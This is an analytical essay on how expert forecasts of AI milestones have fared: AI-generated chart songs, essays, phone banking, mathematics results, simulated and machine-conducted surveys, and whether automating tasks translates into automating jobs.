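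This is good evidence that ordinary participants rarely have ChatGPT answer their surveys. It is much weaker evidence about organised fraud, since a person who runs automated accounts is unlikely to donate their chat history, and a ChatGPT history doesn't show use of other models. The platform was also high-quality, and other opt-in panels may attract more cheating.

Guntuku's results are less reassuring about what would happen if cheating became common. Workers who used AI were almost always paid, even when the study's instructions prohibited AI use. Half of the assisted submissions involved questions with a limited set of answers, which the platform's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover. Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method does so reliably.

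Undetected machine answers would also damage the survey-answer test. If part of the "human" sample comes from language models, a simulation based on a similar model may look more accurate than it is. Comparisons with a randomly selected panel such as Pew's are therefore safer.

### When a machine asks the questions

Machines can also conduct interviews, which is closer to the ESPAI's phone-banking task than simulating respondents is. In the interviews by Park and colleagues, one program read the questions aloud, another transcribed the answers, and GPT-4o either generated a follow-up or moved on. The questions came from an existing interview script and ranged from people's life stories to their experiences of arrest. The researchers told participants beforehand that the interviewer was an AI.

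The 1,052 participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words each. In a pilot, the transcripts were as useful for predicting people's other answers as transcripts from trained human interviewers who followed the same script. That is a demanding comparison for predictive usefulness, but a transcript can meet it and still lack something a sociologist would have asked about.

The interviews may also have been longer than necessary. When the team randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, the twins' agreement with people's survey answers fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A machine interview of about 25 minutes might therefore provide most of the benefit, but it would need its own test, because a random fifth of a two-hour conversation covers more subjects than the first 25 minutes would.

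The study doesn't show whether people in general would agree to such an interview. The 1,052 participants are those who completed both rounds, so we can't tell from that number how many people declined or gave up. They also came from a recruitment firm and received $60 for the first round. Getting people to accept an unpaid call from a machine during dinner would be much harder.

A good experiment would randomly assign people to a human or a machine interviewer before inviting them, with the same questions and payment for both groups. It would compare the share of invited people who start (the response rate) and the share of starters who finish (the completion rate). Both matter because a high completion rate can come from a small group of enthusiasts. If 50 of 1,000 invited people start a machine interview and 45 finish, the completion rate is 90 percent, but only 4.5 percent of the people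 invited have completed the interview. The experiment should also compare the answers, since some people may admit things to a machine that they would hide from a person, while others may answer a machine with less thought.

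## How forecasts for the other tasks turned out

In 2016, AI researchers thought the ESPAI's five other creative and social tasks were much easier than writing a bestseller. They expected all five to become feasible between 2024 and 2027, so those dates have arrived or are close. Machines can probably do two of the five. The evidence on the two song tasks is encouraging but incomplete, and nobody has shown that a machine can match human operators at phone banking.

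The table shows when respondents expected a 50 percent chance of success. The first column comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, which averages the respondents' curves. The next two come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), which grades the 2016 and 2022 surveys task by task. He probably used the median of the raw answers, which can differ from the averaged curve by several years. The last row is a mathematics task, for comparison.

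| Task | 2016, averaged curves | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking | 2024 | 2022 | 2027 | Not shown |
| High-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | Probably met by 2023 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | Probably met in 2022 |
| Song in a named artist's style | 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | Plausible, but no proper test |
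| Top 40 song | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | Probably feasible with human help |
| Theorems for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Claims still need checking |

### Songs on the charts

"US Top 40" most naturally means the top 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart. AI-made songs have entered many charts since 2025, but some charts are much easier to enter than others.

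| Song or act | Chart | Best reported position |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust | Billboard Country Digital Song Sales, 2025 | 1 |
| Xania Monet | Billboard Hot Gospel Songs, 2025 | 3 |
| Enlly Blue | Billboard Rock Digital Song Sales, 2025 | 15 |
| "Like a Prayer" by Josh Fawaz | ARIA Top 20 Australian Singles, 2026 | 2 |
| "Rubberz" by Fenix Flexin | Billboard Hot 100, 2026 | 58 |
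| "The Adult I Dreamed Of" by MEOMURU | Melon Top 100, South Korea, 2026 | 1 |

"Walk My Walk," by the AI-generated country singer Breaking Rust, spent at least three weeks at number one on a Billboard chart, according to The Needle Drop's *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart*. But ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) says a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, so the ranking is weak evidence of a popular hit.

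Mixmag Asia gives the chart positions for Xania Monet and Enlly Blue. Sportskeeda reports that Monet also entered Adult R&B Airplay, a radio chart. That is more impressive than a place on a sales chart alone, because a few fans can push a song up a sales chart by buying downloads but can't easily make radio stations play it.

"Rubberz" came closest to the US Top 40. Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper, released it in June 2026 and denied for months that it was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) describes the evidence that it was. The producer Medasin easily reproduced the vocal style with Treblo, a music generator, and found Treblo's former name in the filename of an early snippet. Treblo's detector then rated the song "very likely" to have been made with Treblo. The company claims the detector's false-positive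 rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Fenix later admitted that AI had played a part, but said it had nothing to do with the recording process, according to Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI*. Complex still calls "Rubberz" the first fully AI-generated track on the Hot 100. If that is right, no fully AI-generated track had reached the Top 40 by August 2026, when "Rubberz" had peaked at 58. Fenix was already known as a member of Shoreline Mafia, which may have helped the song.

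The Korean hit, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", reached number one on Melon, South Korea's largest music streaming service, on 13 November 2026. It had no established fan base or television promotion, according to The Korea Times' *AI music tops local chart* (2026), and it spread through short videos. It was still at number one a week later, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026).

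MEOMURU is a project by two professional songwriters, and the newspaper's accounts differ on how they used Suno, another music generator. According to one, they wrote the lyrics, used Suno for the melody, arrangement and vocals, then refined the melody and chords and corrected the singer's unnatural Korean pronunciation. The other mentions Suno only for the vocals and credits people with the songwriting. If the second account is right, the hit shows only that a machine can sing a popular song, since people composed it.

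The Australian hit has a similar limitation, because its tune and words had already been a hit. Fawaz's track has AI-generated vocals and drums, but it is a cover of a Madonna song, according to My Modern Met's *Australia Bans Fully AI-Generated Music From Its Official Song Charts* (2026).

These songs make it likely that a leading lab could now produce a song good enough for the US Top 40, at least with some human help. That would be close to the date researchers forecast in 2016. The main doubts are whether a machine could do it unaided and whether success in Korea would carry over to the United States.

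New chart rules will make these doubts harder to resolve. In July 2026 a group of record companies proposed that charts admit songs made with AI only if they are "substantially human-made". IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide, has applied this rule to the charts it manages and is working to extend it to more than 20 others, according to Music Business Worldwide's *IFPI rolls out labels' AI chart-eligibility rules across its global network*. Australia's charts adopted a similar rule from 31 August, and Melon rejects tracks generated from prompts alone.

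Under such rules, the more closely a song meets a strict reading of the milestone, the less likely it is to chart. Billboard had no such ban when Mint's *Billboard has excluded human performers from its music charts before* urged it to adopt one. If Billboard adopts a ban, the absence of a fully machine-made song from the Hot 100 will no longer be evidence about what machines can compose.

Charts can also overstate how popular an AI track is. The record companies say that AI tracks are "commonly associated with streaming fraud", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. The companies have an interest in saying this because they compete with these tracks, but anyone judging a chart position should still check whether the listeners were real.

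### Imitating a named artist

In 2023 the researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 a machine could fool experienced listeners with a song in a named artist's style.

Many people fail to notice that a song is AI-generated. The Korea Times' *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts* (2026) says listeners often learn this only afterwards, and heise online's *Walk My Walk* says the country hit doesn't really sound like an AI creation. These listeners mostly weren't trying to spot AI, so their impressions are weaker evidence than a blind test.

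Mixmag Asia also links to a story headlined as finding that 97 percent of people "can't tell the difference" between AI and human music. The meaning of that figure depends on how the test was scored. Someone who guesses at random on five songs has about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one wrong, so if a single mistake counts as being unable to tell, the figure could mean that people were only guessing. It would mean they did much worse than guessing if the test counts only people who get most songs wrong.

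Experienced listeners may do better. All the musicians interviewed for POW's *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) believed that Fenix had used AI on "Rubberz", and he later admitted it. But they had heard the public accusations, and POW doesn't report how many human-made songs they would have wrongly accused.

Even a perfect score on a general test of AI music would not show that AI can do this task, because a song can sound human without sounding like Taylor Swift. POW calls "Rubberz" a pastiche of the Smiths, a British band, which suggests that a generator can evoke a style. But Fenix released the song under his own name, and nobody seems to have mistaken it for a lost Smiths recording.

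A proper test is difficult because fans already know Swift's released songs. Researchers would need unreleased songs by her, or fans who had not yet heard a new album. A company that imitated a famous singer would also risk a lawsuit. Labs therefore have good reasons not to attempt this task in public, even if they could do it, so it remains unclear whether AI can.

### Essays and questions with no settled answer

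Alexander judged in 2023 that AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. He calls the 2016 respondents' prediction of 2023 "exactly right". But the averaged curve gives 2026, which is about three years too late.

The plagiarism half of the standard is easier to meet, because a language model normally composes new sentences. A model could still fail if it reproduced a memorised passage, or if several students handed in nearly identical essays.

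Alexander doesn't cite any marks for the grading half, so his verdict rests on judgement rather than a trial. In a simple trial, teachers would mark a mix of student and machine essays on the same questions without knowing which were which. Someone would also check the facts and sources, because a teacher with 30 essays to mark might miss an invented quotation in fluent writing. Still, a well-organised short essay on the whaling industry is a modest task for a language model, and models probably met the milestone by 2023.

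Alexander also says that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could give good answers to questions with no settled answer. Researchers surveyed a few months before its release had expected this in 2032. Grace and colleagues report that, in the fixed-probabilities group, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates about 5 years earlier than those surveyed in 2022 (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.9 years), the second-largest such shift after the bestseller's.

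This verdict depends on what "good" means. A model can list the main theories of why birth rates fall, but it can also overstate the evidence or cite a study that doesn't exist. Anyone who requires answers as reliable as a specialist's could reasonably put the date later than 2022.

### Phone banking

In 2016, researchers expected phone banking to become feasible before any of the other four tasks. In June 2023, Alexander marked it as not yet achieved, and later evidence doesn't establish that it has been. Park and colleagues' AI interviewer held two-hour conversations with more than a thousand people, which shows that machines can sustain a long spoken exchange. But a bank's operator also has to solve customers' problems, such as replacing a card or finding a missing payment, which an interviewer doesn't have to do.

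The figures companies like to quote can overstate success. Suppose a bank's machine takes 100 calls and passes 20 to a human operator. If 10 of the other 80 callers hung up in frustration and another 15 rang back about the same problem, the machine solved only 55 calls, not 80. Human operators also lose some callers, so to compare the two, the bank would have to count their failures in the same way.

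Easy calls can also distort the comparison. If the machine answers questions about opening hours and people handle suspected fraud, the machine may have the higher success rate while being much worse at the job. For a fair comparison, the bank would have to assign callers at random to the machine or a person before knowing what they wanted. It would then compare how many of each group's problems were solved a week later and how satisfied the callers were, including those who gave up.

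Until a bank publishes a comparison of this kind, "not shown" is a better verdict than either "met" or "failed".

### Grading the surveys as a whole

Alexander judged the 2016 survey "just right" overall. Of the 32 tasks, he counted six that machines achieved earlier than the researchers predicted and six that they achieved later or had not achieved by the predicted date. He warns that deciding when AI first managed something is hard and subjective. His own tables show this, since one lists two tasks (transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video) as achieved and the others list them as not achieved.

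His verdict is also out of date, because many of the forecasts had not yet come due when he gave it. In his list, the 2016 respondents gave 28 of the 32 tasks a date of 2026 or earlier. He had marked 11 of those as achieved, and the other 17 can be judged by the end of 2026. They include phone banking, both song tasks, and several physical tasks, such as folding laundry and assembling Lego. If machines still can't do most of the 17 by then, the 2016 respondents will look too optimistic.

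The 2022 survey did much worse by his count, with nine tasks achieved early and none late. Part of this result comes from grading the forecasts after only a year. The earliest date in the 2022 list was 2024, so no task could have been late by June 2023.

Even so, there is good evidence that the 2022 dates were too late. Alexander reports that eight of the nine tasks were achieved before the date by which the researchers gave them even a 10 percent chance. If the forecasts had been reliable, this would eventually happen to only about three of the 32 tasks. Some of the eight had been achieved before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the respondents forecast that task for 2027.

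Alexander suspects that researchers tend to give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical forecast date for a task moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, if researchers had kept their original dates, and six years, if they had always said "about ten years from now". On this view, the 2016 group did well partly because their usual "five to ten years" happened to match the pace of progress.

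### Tasks that nobody has seriously tried

Some of these grades are unreliable because a task can be feasible before any lab attempts it.

Researchers in both surveys expected AI to beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a mobile game, before it managed any of the other tasks. Alexander found in 2023 that AI still hadn't done so, and made this his main example of poor forecasting. But leading labs have little to gain from winning at Angry Birds. Without a serious attempt, the failure may reflect labs' priorities as much as their abilities.

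A fairer grading would separate tasks that labs have tried and failed to do from tasks they haven't tried. One could then grade the survey twice, first counting every untried task as feasible and then counting none of them. The untried tasks don't matter much if the two grades are similar, but if the grades differ widely, it is too early to grade the survey with confidence.

The same problem affects the song in Taylor Swift's style, because legal risk discourages attempts. The lack of a robot that folds laundry as quickly as a shop worker would be better evidence that the task is hard, because such a robot would be valuable to the company that built it.

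### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters can do better when a question is precise and the deadline is near. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so their views were far from typical of the ESPAI's respondents.

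| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
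| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. People can extrapolate benchmark scores, and a year leaves little time for surprises. Forecasters have neither advantage when predicting when a machine will write a hit song.

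The forecasters did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected about half the revenue the three companies reached, and overestimated how many Americans would see technology as the country's main problem. The starting revenue figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a better figure, the two- to threefold growth many respondents mentioned would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

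The bestseller and Top 40 tasks are probably more like the revenue question than the benchmarks, since all three depend partly on what people will buy. Accurate forecasts of test scores therefore only weakly support forecasts about popular culture. Respondents who expected human-level AI (HLMI) by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### Mathematics and the order of the tasks

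A survey's forecasts can be useful even if every date is wrong, as long as the tasks are in the right order. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

The 2016 survey did somewhat better. If each task that Alexander marked as achieved is paired with each one he didn't, the averaged forecasts put the achieved task earlier in about two-thirds of the pairs, compared with half for random guessing. Much of this success comes from three tasks that the researchers thought were more than 30 years away and that were still undone in 2023: writing a bestseller, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest, and proving publishable theorems. Without them, the share falls to about 60 percent.

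That part of the order may now prove wrong because of mathematics too. In 2023, researchers expected machines to write a bestseller within ten years, prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22, and solve a long-standing unsolved problem in 27. The order will be wrong if machines do either mathematics task before they write a bestseller.

This may already have happened. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result by an unreleased model on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether solutions to these equations always remain smooth. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

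A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true as written. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean version states the problem they care about, and decide whether the result is important enough for a top journal. OpenAI's announcement alone doesn't settle either question, so some of the 722 manuscripts could be correct but unpublishable.

Under the ESPAI description of the theorem task, the machine also has to produce publishable results "routinely and autonomously" and choose the theorems itself. If OpenAI's mathematicians picked the problems, even hundreds of good papers might not be enough. The other task is easier to judge, since the machine gets a list of famous unsolved problems and has to solve one "without more input from humans". It doesn't have to be a Millennium Prize Problem. A confirmed solution would meet this milestone about 24 years before the date forecast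 in 2023.

Benchmark results make rapid progress in mathematics more plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts gave even odds that AI would reach 55 percent on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier. But FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find and prove something new.

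One plausible reason for the reversal is that mathematical work is easier to check. A lab can have a computer grade millions of attempted solutions and train a model on the results, but it has no comparable way to find out whether readers would enjoy a novel. The researchers may have ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people. Far more people can tell a good story than can prove an important theorem, but that difference is a poor guide to which task a lab can train a machine to do.

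## From single tasks to the automation of jobs

A machine that writes a bestseller has done one part of a novelist's job. How much this reveals about the rest of the job, or about other jobs, depends on how tasks combine into occupations. Creative and social tasks are especially important to this debate because an influential 2013 forecast put them among the last that machines would master.

### Why creative and social work looked safe

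Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated in their working paper, *The Future of Employment*, that 47 percent of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics. They argue that, with enough data, machines can learn almost any task that doesn't involve one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Perception and manipulation is a bottleneck because robots struggle to recognise and handle irregular objects in a cluttered home.

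Their model of production shows why a bottleneck matters. With simpler letters than theirs, it is

Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, S is human work on tasks that computers can do, C is the computers' work and N is human work on bottleneck tasks. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on the bottleneck tasks. The formula adds S and C, so a computer can take a worker's place on those tasks. But N multiplies the result, so output is zero without bottleneck work. If β is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in S + C raises output only tenfold unless people also do more bottleneck work. The model predicts that workers will move into the bottleneck tasks as computing gets cheaper.

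Frey and Osborne accepted that machines could produce novel work. The drawing program AARON had already produced thousands of pictures, and David Cope's EMI software composed music in the styles of human composers. The main obstacle, in their view, was stating what people value in a story or a joke clearly enough to program it. Language models partly avoid this obstacle because they learn from examples and people's ratings instead of explicit rules.

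Frey and Osborne, quoted in Ross Dawson's *As more jobs are automated*, predicted a wave of automation, then a slowdown, then a second wave that would depend mainly on overcoming the creative and social bottlenecks. They rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as being at low risk of automation. On this view, a machine-written bestseller would be a sign that the second wave had begun.

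### What generative AI changed

Ten years later, *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (Frey and Osborne, 2023) moved two of the three boundaries. Frey and Osborne concluded that AI may now be able to replace people in many social tasks that don't require meeting in person, and they expect call-centre operators and travel agents to disappear. They still think people will handle long-standing relationships, because a model's false statements can damage a company's reputation. Amazon, for example, gives leading brands a human account manager and uses AI for smaller contracts.

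For creative work, they distinguish between recombining old ideas and inventing new ones. They think generative AI is best suited to sequels. It might write another Batman plot, which would probably be "dull and full of holes" without human input, but it would not come up with Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. They argue that nobody can specify in advance what a breakthrough should look like, so developers have no target for training a model.

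This distinction does little to protect popular novelists from automation. Readers of thrillers and romances often want something close to the last book they enjoyed. For example, the eleventh Molly Murphy mystery reached the New York Times bestseller list. A machine that could only write sequels might therefore still meet the bestseller milestone.

Frey and Osborne also argue that language models drift towards average human performance because they learn from huge amounts of ordinary text. They expect models to compete with average writers rather than stars, unless someone finds a way to train them on much smaller, carefully chosen collections. The fine-tuned models whose writing trained writers preferred in blind tests were trained in roughly this way. Those tests covered only short excerpts, but they weaken the claim that models are limited to average performance.

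Their technical forecast has held up less well. In 2023 they suspected that language models might be close to their upper limit, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey says the 2013 bottlenecks will continue to constrain automation "in the absence of major breakthroughs". That condition makes the prediction hard to test, because if it fails, the failure could be attributed to a breakthrough.

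### From a task to an occupation

Even if machines pass one milestone after another, it doesn't follow that the jobs containing those tasks will go. Suppose a worker spends 60 hours out of every 100 on a task that a machine learns to do instantly and almost for free. The other 40 hours of work remain, so one worker can now produce two and a half times as much. No further improvement in the machine's performance of that task can raise this limit. (In Frey and Osborne's formula the constraint is softer, since extra machine work always adds something.)

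The effect on jobs then depends on demand. If customers buy two and a half times as much at the new price, every worker is still needed. If they buy only 25 percent more, half the workers are enough. Workers in related jobs may benefit. Frey and Osborne expect machines to take over copy editing but point out that cheaper books could create other jobs in publishing.

At software companies, the tasks left to people are already holding up the work. In *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, Lorica (2026) and Neil Thompson, director of MIT's FutureTech research group, discuss why more AI-generated code hasn't led to more software releases. A likely reason is that people still have to test the code and decide what is worth releasing.

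A job can also vanish when no machine can do its tasks. Frey and Osborne note that lamplighters lost their work even though nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Electric streetlights with individual switches first made the job so easy that children could do it on their way to school. Later, substations controlled the lights and hardly anyone needed a lamplighter. Counting the tasks that a machine could do would not have predicted this. Novelists could lose their work in a similar way if readers gave up novels for some other entertainment that AI makes possible.

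The table applies the argument to two occupations, using the evidence on machine-written novels and simulated respondents.

| Task | What models can do | What still limits the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Novelist:** drafting | Write a whole novel from an outline | Devising a plot worth following |
| Revising | Find repetition and some contradictions | Choosing between two decent versions |
| Publicity | Write posts and advertisements | Getting attention in a crowded market |
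| Readers' trust | Pass as human if nobody discloses the AI | Readers who want a human author |
| **Survey researcher:** question design | Draft questions and try them on simulated respondents | Deciding what the client needs to know |
| Sampling | Help to prepare lists and invitations | Persuading the selected people to answer |
| Fieldwork | Conduct interviews | Finding real people and checking that they are real |
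| Analysis | Write code and summarise results | Judging whether a result is believable |

### Novelists' work and income

Coral Hart's output of about one book every 40 hours suggests that drafting can take up almost none of a novelist's working time. The work that remains depends on the novelist. Someone who publishes under a dozen pen names needs little personal trust from readers, while an author who tours bookshops and answers letters also offers readers a relationship. Frey and Osborne expect this kind of contact to become more valuable as AI gets better at everything online.

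Readers' preference for a human author could protect some novelists even after full automation of labor (FAOL), since the ESPAI's instructions exclude any advantage that comes from simply being human. But the preference seems fairly weak, because ratings dropped only slightly when researchers disclosed AI's role, and it can't affect readers who don't know AI was involved.

Demand is a bigger problem for novelists than for many other workers, because reading takes time. Frey and Osborne argue that people would probably not watch much more television if it were cheaper and better, since the day has a fixed length. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon have grown two and a half times since late 2022, but people's reading time is very unlikely to have grown as much. Most of the new books must compete for hours that people would otherwise have spent on other books.

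Frey and Osborne therefore predict that established writers will face more competition and lower pay and that novices will gain, but they do not predict mass unemployment. They compare AI to satellite navigation, which made a driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, according to earlier research that Frey took part in.

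The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the prediction of more competition but doesn't test the one about pay, because the two large studies of Amazon books measured copies sold and customer ratings, not authors' incomes. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with substantial AI text had about 20 percent of the sales in self-published genre fiction. As a rough estimate, if total sales had stayed the same since early 2023, all the other novels together would have lost about a fifth of their sales. The loss would be smaller if AI novels attracted new readers, and some authors who lost sales may also have written AI novels.

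The best-documented losses of commissions in 2026 were the cancelled deals for *Shy Girl* and Jerry Falade's novel, which followed suspicions of AI use. Those cases show that publishers will drop a book to avoid AI text, at least when the dispute is public. They don't show what happens in less visible work, such as ghostwriting or advertising copy, where a client may be happy to replace the writer. A much better test of AI's effect on commissions would be to follow the same writers' earnings from 2022 onwards, counting contracts and self-publishing separately.

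### Survey researchers' work

A machine that asks survey questions may put interviewers out of work, but somebody still has to design the survey, choose the sample and persuade people to take part. If a machine also answers the questions, most of the fieldwork disappears.

The evidence is much better for machine interviewers, whose transcripts were about as useful for prediction as those of trained human interviewers. Simulated respondents are still too inaccurate for a client who needs reliable figures on a new question.

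Cheap simulations could increase the demand for real surveys if researchers use them to discard bad questions and then test the good ones on people. But they could reduce it if clients accept a plausible number without checking. Automated cheating creates extra work, because survey companies have to confirm that their respondents are human. The studies of simulated respondents measured accuracy and cheating, not fees or employment, so they can't show whether the net effect is more paid survey work or less.

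Even a clear fall in the number of interviewers or writers would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that many economists attribute rising graduate unemployment to high interest rates, and regard companies' talk of AI layoffs as an excuse for bad management. Comparing interviewing and writing with jobs that faced the same interest rates but are less exposed to AI would help isolate AI's effect.

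### Why the dates for tasks and jobs are so far apart

The ESPAI's respondents also seem to see a large gap between doing tasks and doing jobs. The table shows when their aggregate forecasts reach 50 percent. The first two rows come from Grace and colleagues and the third from Portfolio.hu.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
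| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If an occupation consists of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Forecasts nevertheless place FAOL later than HLMI, and although the gap between them has almost halved since 2022, it is still longer than most careers.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that no major disruption interrupts science. This could explain a 69-year gap on its own only if respondents thought a very damaging disruption quite likely. Another is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

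Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility and instead estimated when employers would adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report drafted mostly by language models under human supervision, makes a similar mistake when it describes the FAOL forecast as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out.

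The order of the questions is another possible cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate has a reason to give a late date for all jobs, since one such job is enough to delay FAOL.

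The dates for a 10 percent chance fit this explanation. In the 2023 survey they were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. The two curves separate mainly at higher probabilities, as expected if a sizeable minority thought that some occupation would not be automated for a century or more. Such respondents have a large effect on the 50 percent date when AI Impacts averages everyone's curves. A future survey could test this explanation by giving a random half of the respondents the same list of occupations before the HLMI question. If their HLMI dates were decades later than the other half's, the order of the questions would explain much of the gap.

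Grace and colleagues sorted the answers about the last jobs into standard occupational groups. The five most common were:

- computer and mathematical work (91 answers)
- life, physical and social science (77)
- healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56)
- management (49)
- arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39)

Novelists belong to the last group, and US occupational statistics place survey researchers in the second. So the 2023 respondents as a whole expected a machine-written bestseller within ten years, while some of them named the arts among the last areas where people would keep their jobs. These views are compatible if a novelist's job involves more than writing novels. The list may also reflect what respondents know best. AI research came first on it, and AI researchers can easily think of reasons why their own field is hard.

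### Whether task milestones are a warning

The case for an early warning is now strongest for computer work. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems could complete only seconds-long research tasks in 2023 and now complete some that take experts hours or days. The paper cites Anthropic's estimate that AI did 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

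*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) makes the stronger claim that leading companies are close to handing the execution of research entirely to AI. It reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday, and that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code merged at Anthropic. Researchers would have been badly prepared for this shift if they had treated each coding benchmark as an isolated trick.

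A milestone in fiction could also be a warning, because one general model can write novels, answer customers and analyse data. Success at one task makes success at the others more likely, especially if the lab did not train the model specifically for that task. A model built only to write thrillers would be much weaker evidence. AI research matters more than fiction in one respect, because better AI researchers could speed up progress on every other task.

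However, these figures come from companies with an interest in appearing advanced, and they measure work rather than jobs. A company can have AI write 90 percent of its code and still need its engineers to decide what to build. According to the first paper, GPT-6 also fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that no such milestone will suddenly end employment. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at one of the conferences that the ESPAI samples, he compares AI to electricity. Discovering the principles of electromagnetism was an early stage, and the economic effects depended on what people later built and how widely they used it. He says the public tends to take rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's job, although deployment depends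 on much more than capability.

Narayanan expects jobs to become "radically different" and calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. He also accepts that self-improving AI could break the usual pattern, although he doesn't believe even this would put everyone out of work at once. His disagreement with people who see milestones as warnings is therefore mainly about speed. In his interview with Lorica, Thompson similarly expects gradual effects on most occupations, partly because introducing AI has fixed costs that large firms can bear more easily than small ones.

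Books provide some evidence for both fast and slow adoption. Self-published authors adopted AI very quickly, and about half of new Amazon e-books contained AI text within three years of ChatGPT's release. These authors could start using a chatbot immediately, without needing approval. At large publishers, contracts and reputations have slowed or stopped adoption. A milestone is likely to be a more urgent warning for people whose customers can switch to AI without anyone's permission.

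Survey data suggest that people disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. The data don't show whether these beliefs about the step from tasks to jobs are correct.

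### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute survey of April and May 2026 used a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that falls between automating a single task and automating all jobs. An AI system qualifies if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour. By this definition, AGI could exist even if a tenth of a novelist's tasks still needed a person and a human novelist was cheaper than the AI.

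The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, someone who held all the median expert's views would put the overall chance at 50 percent around 2057. That is about 15 years later than the ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI, even though the panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, which may explain part of the difference.

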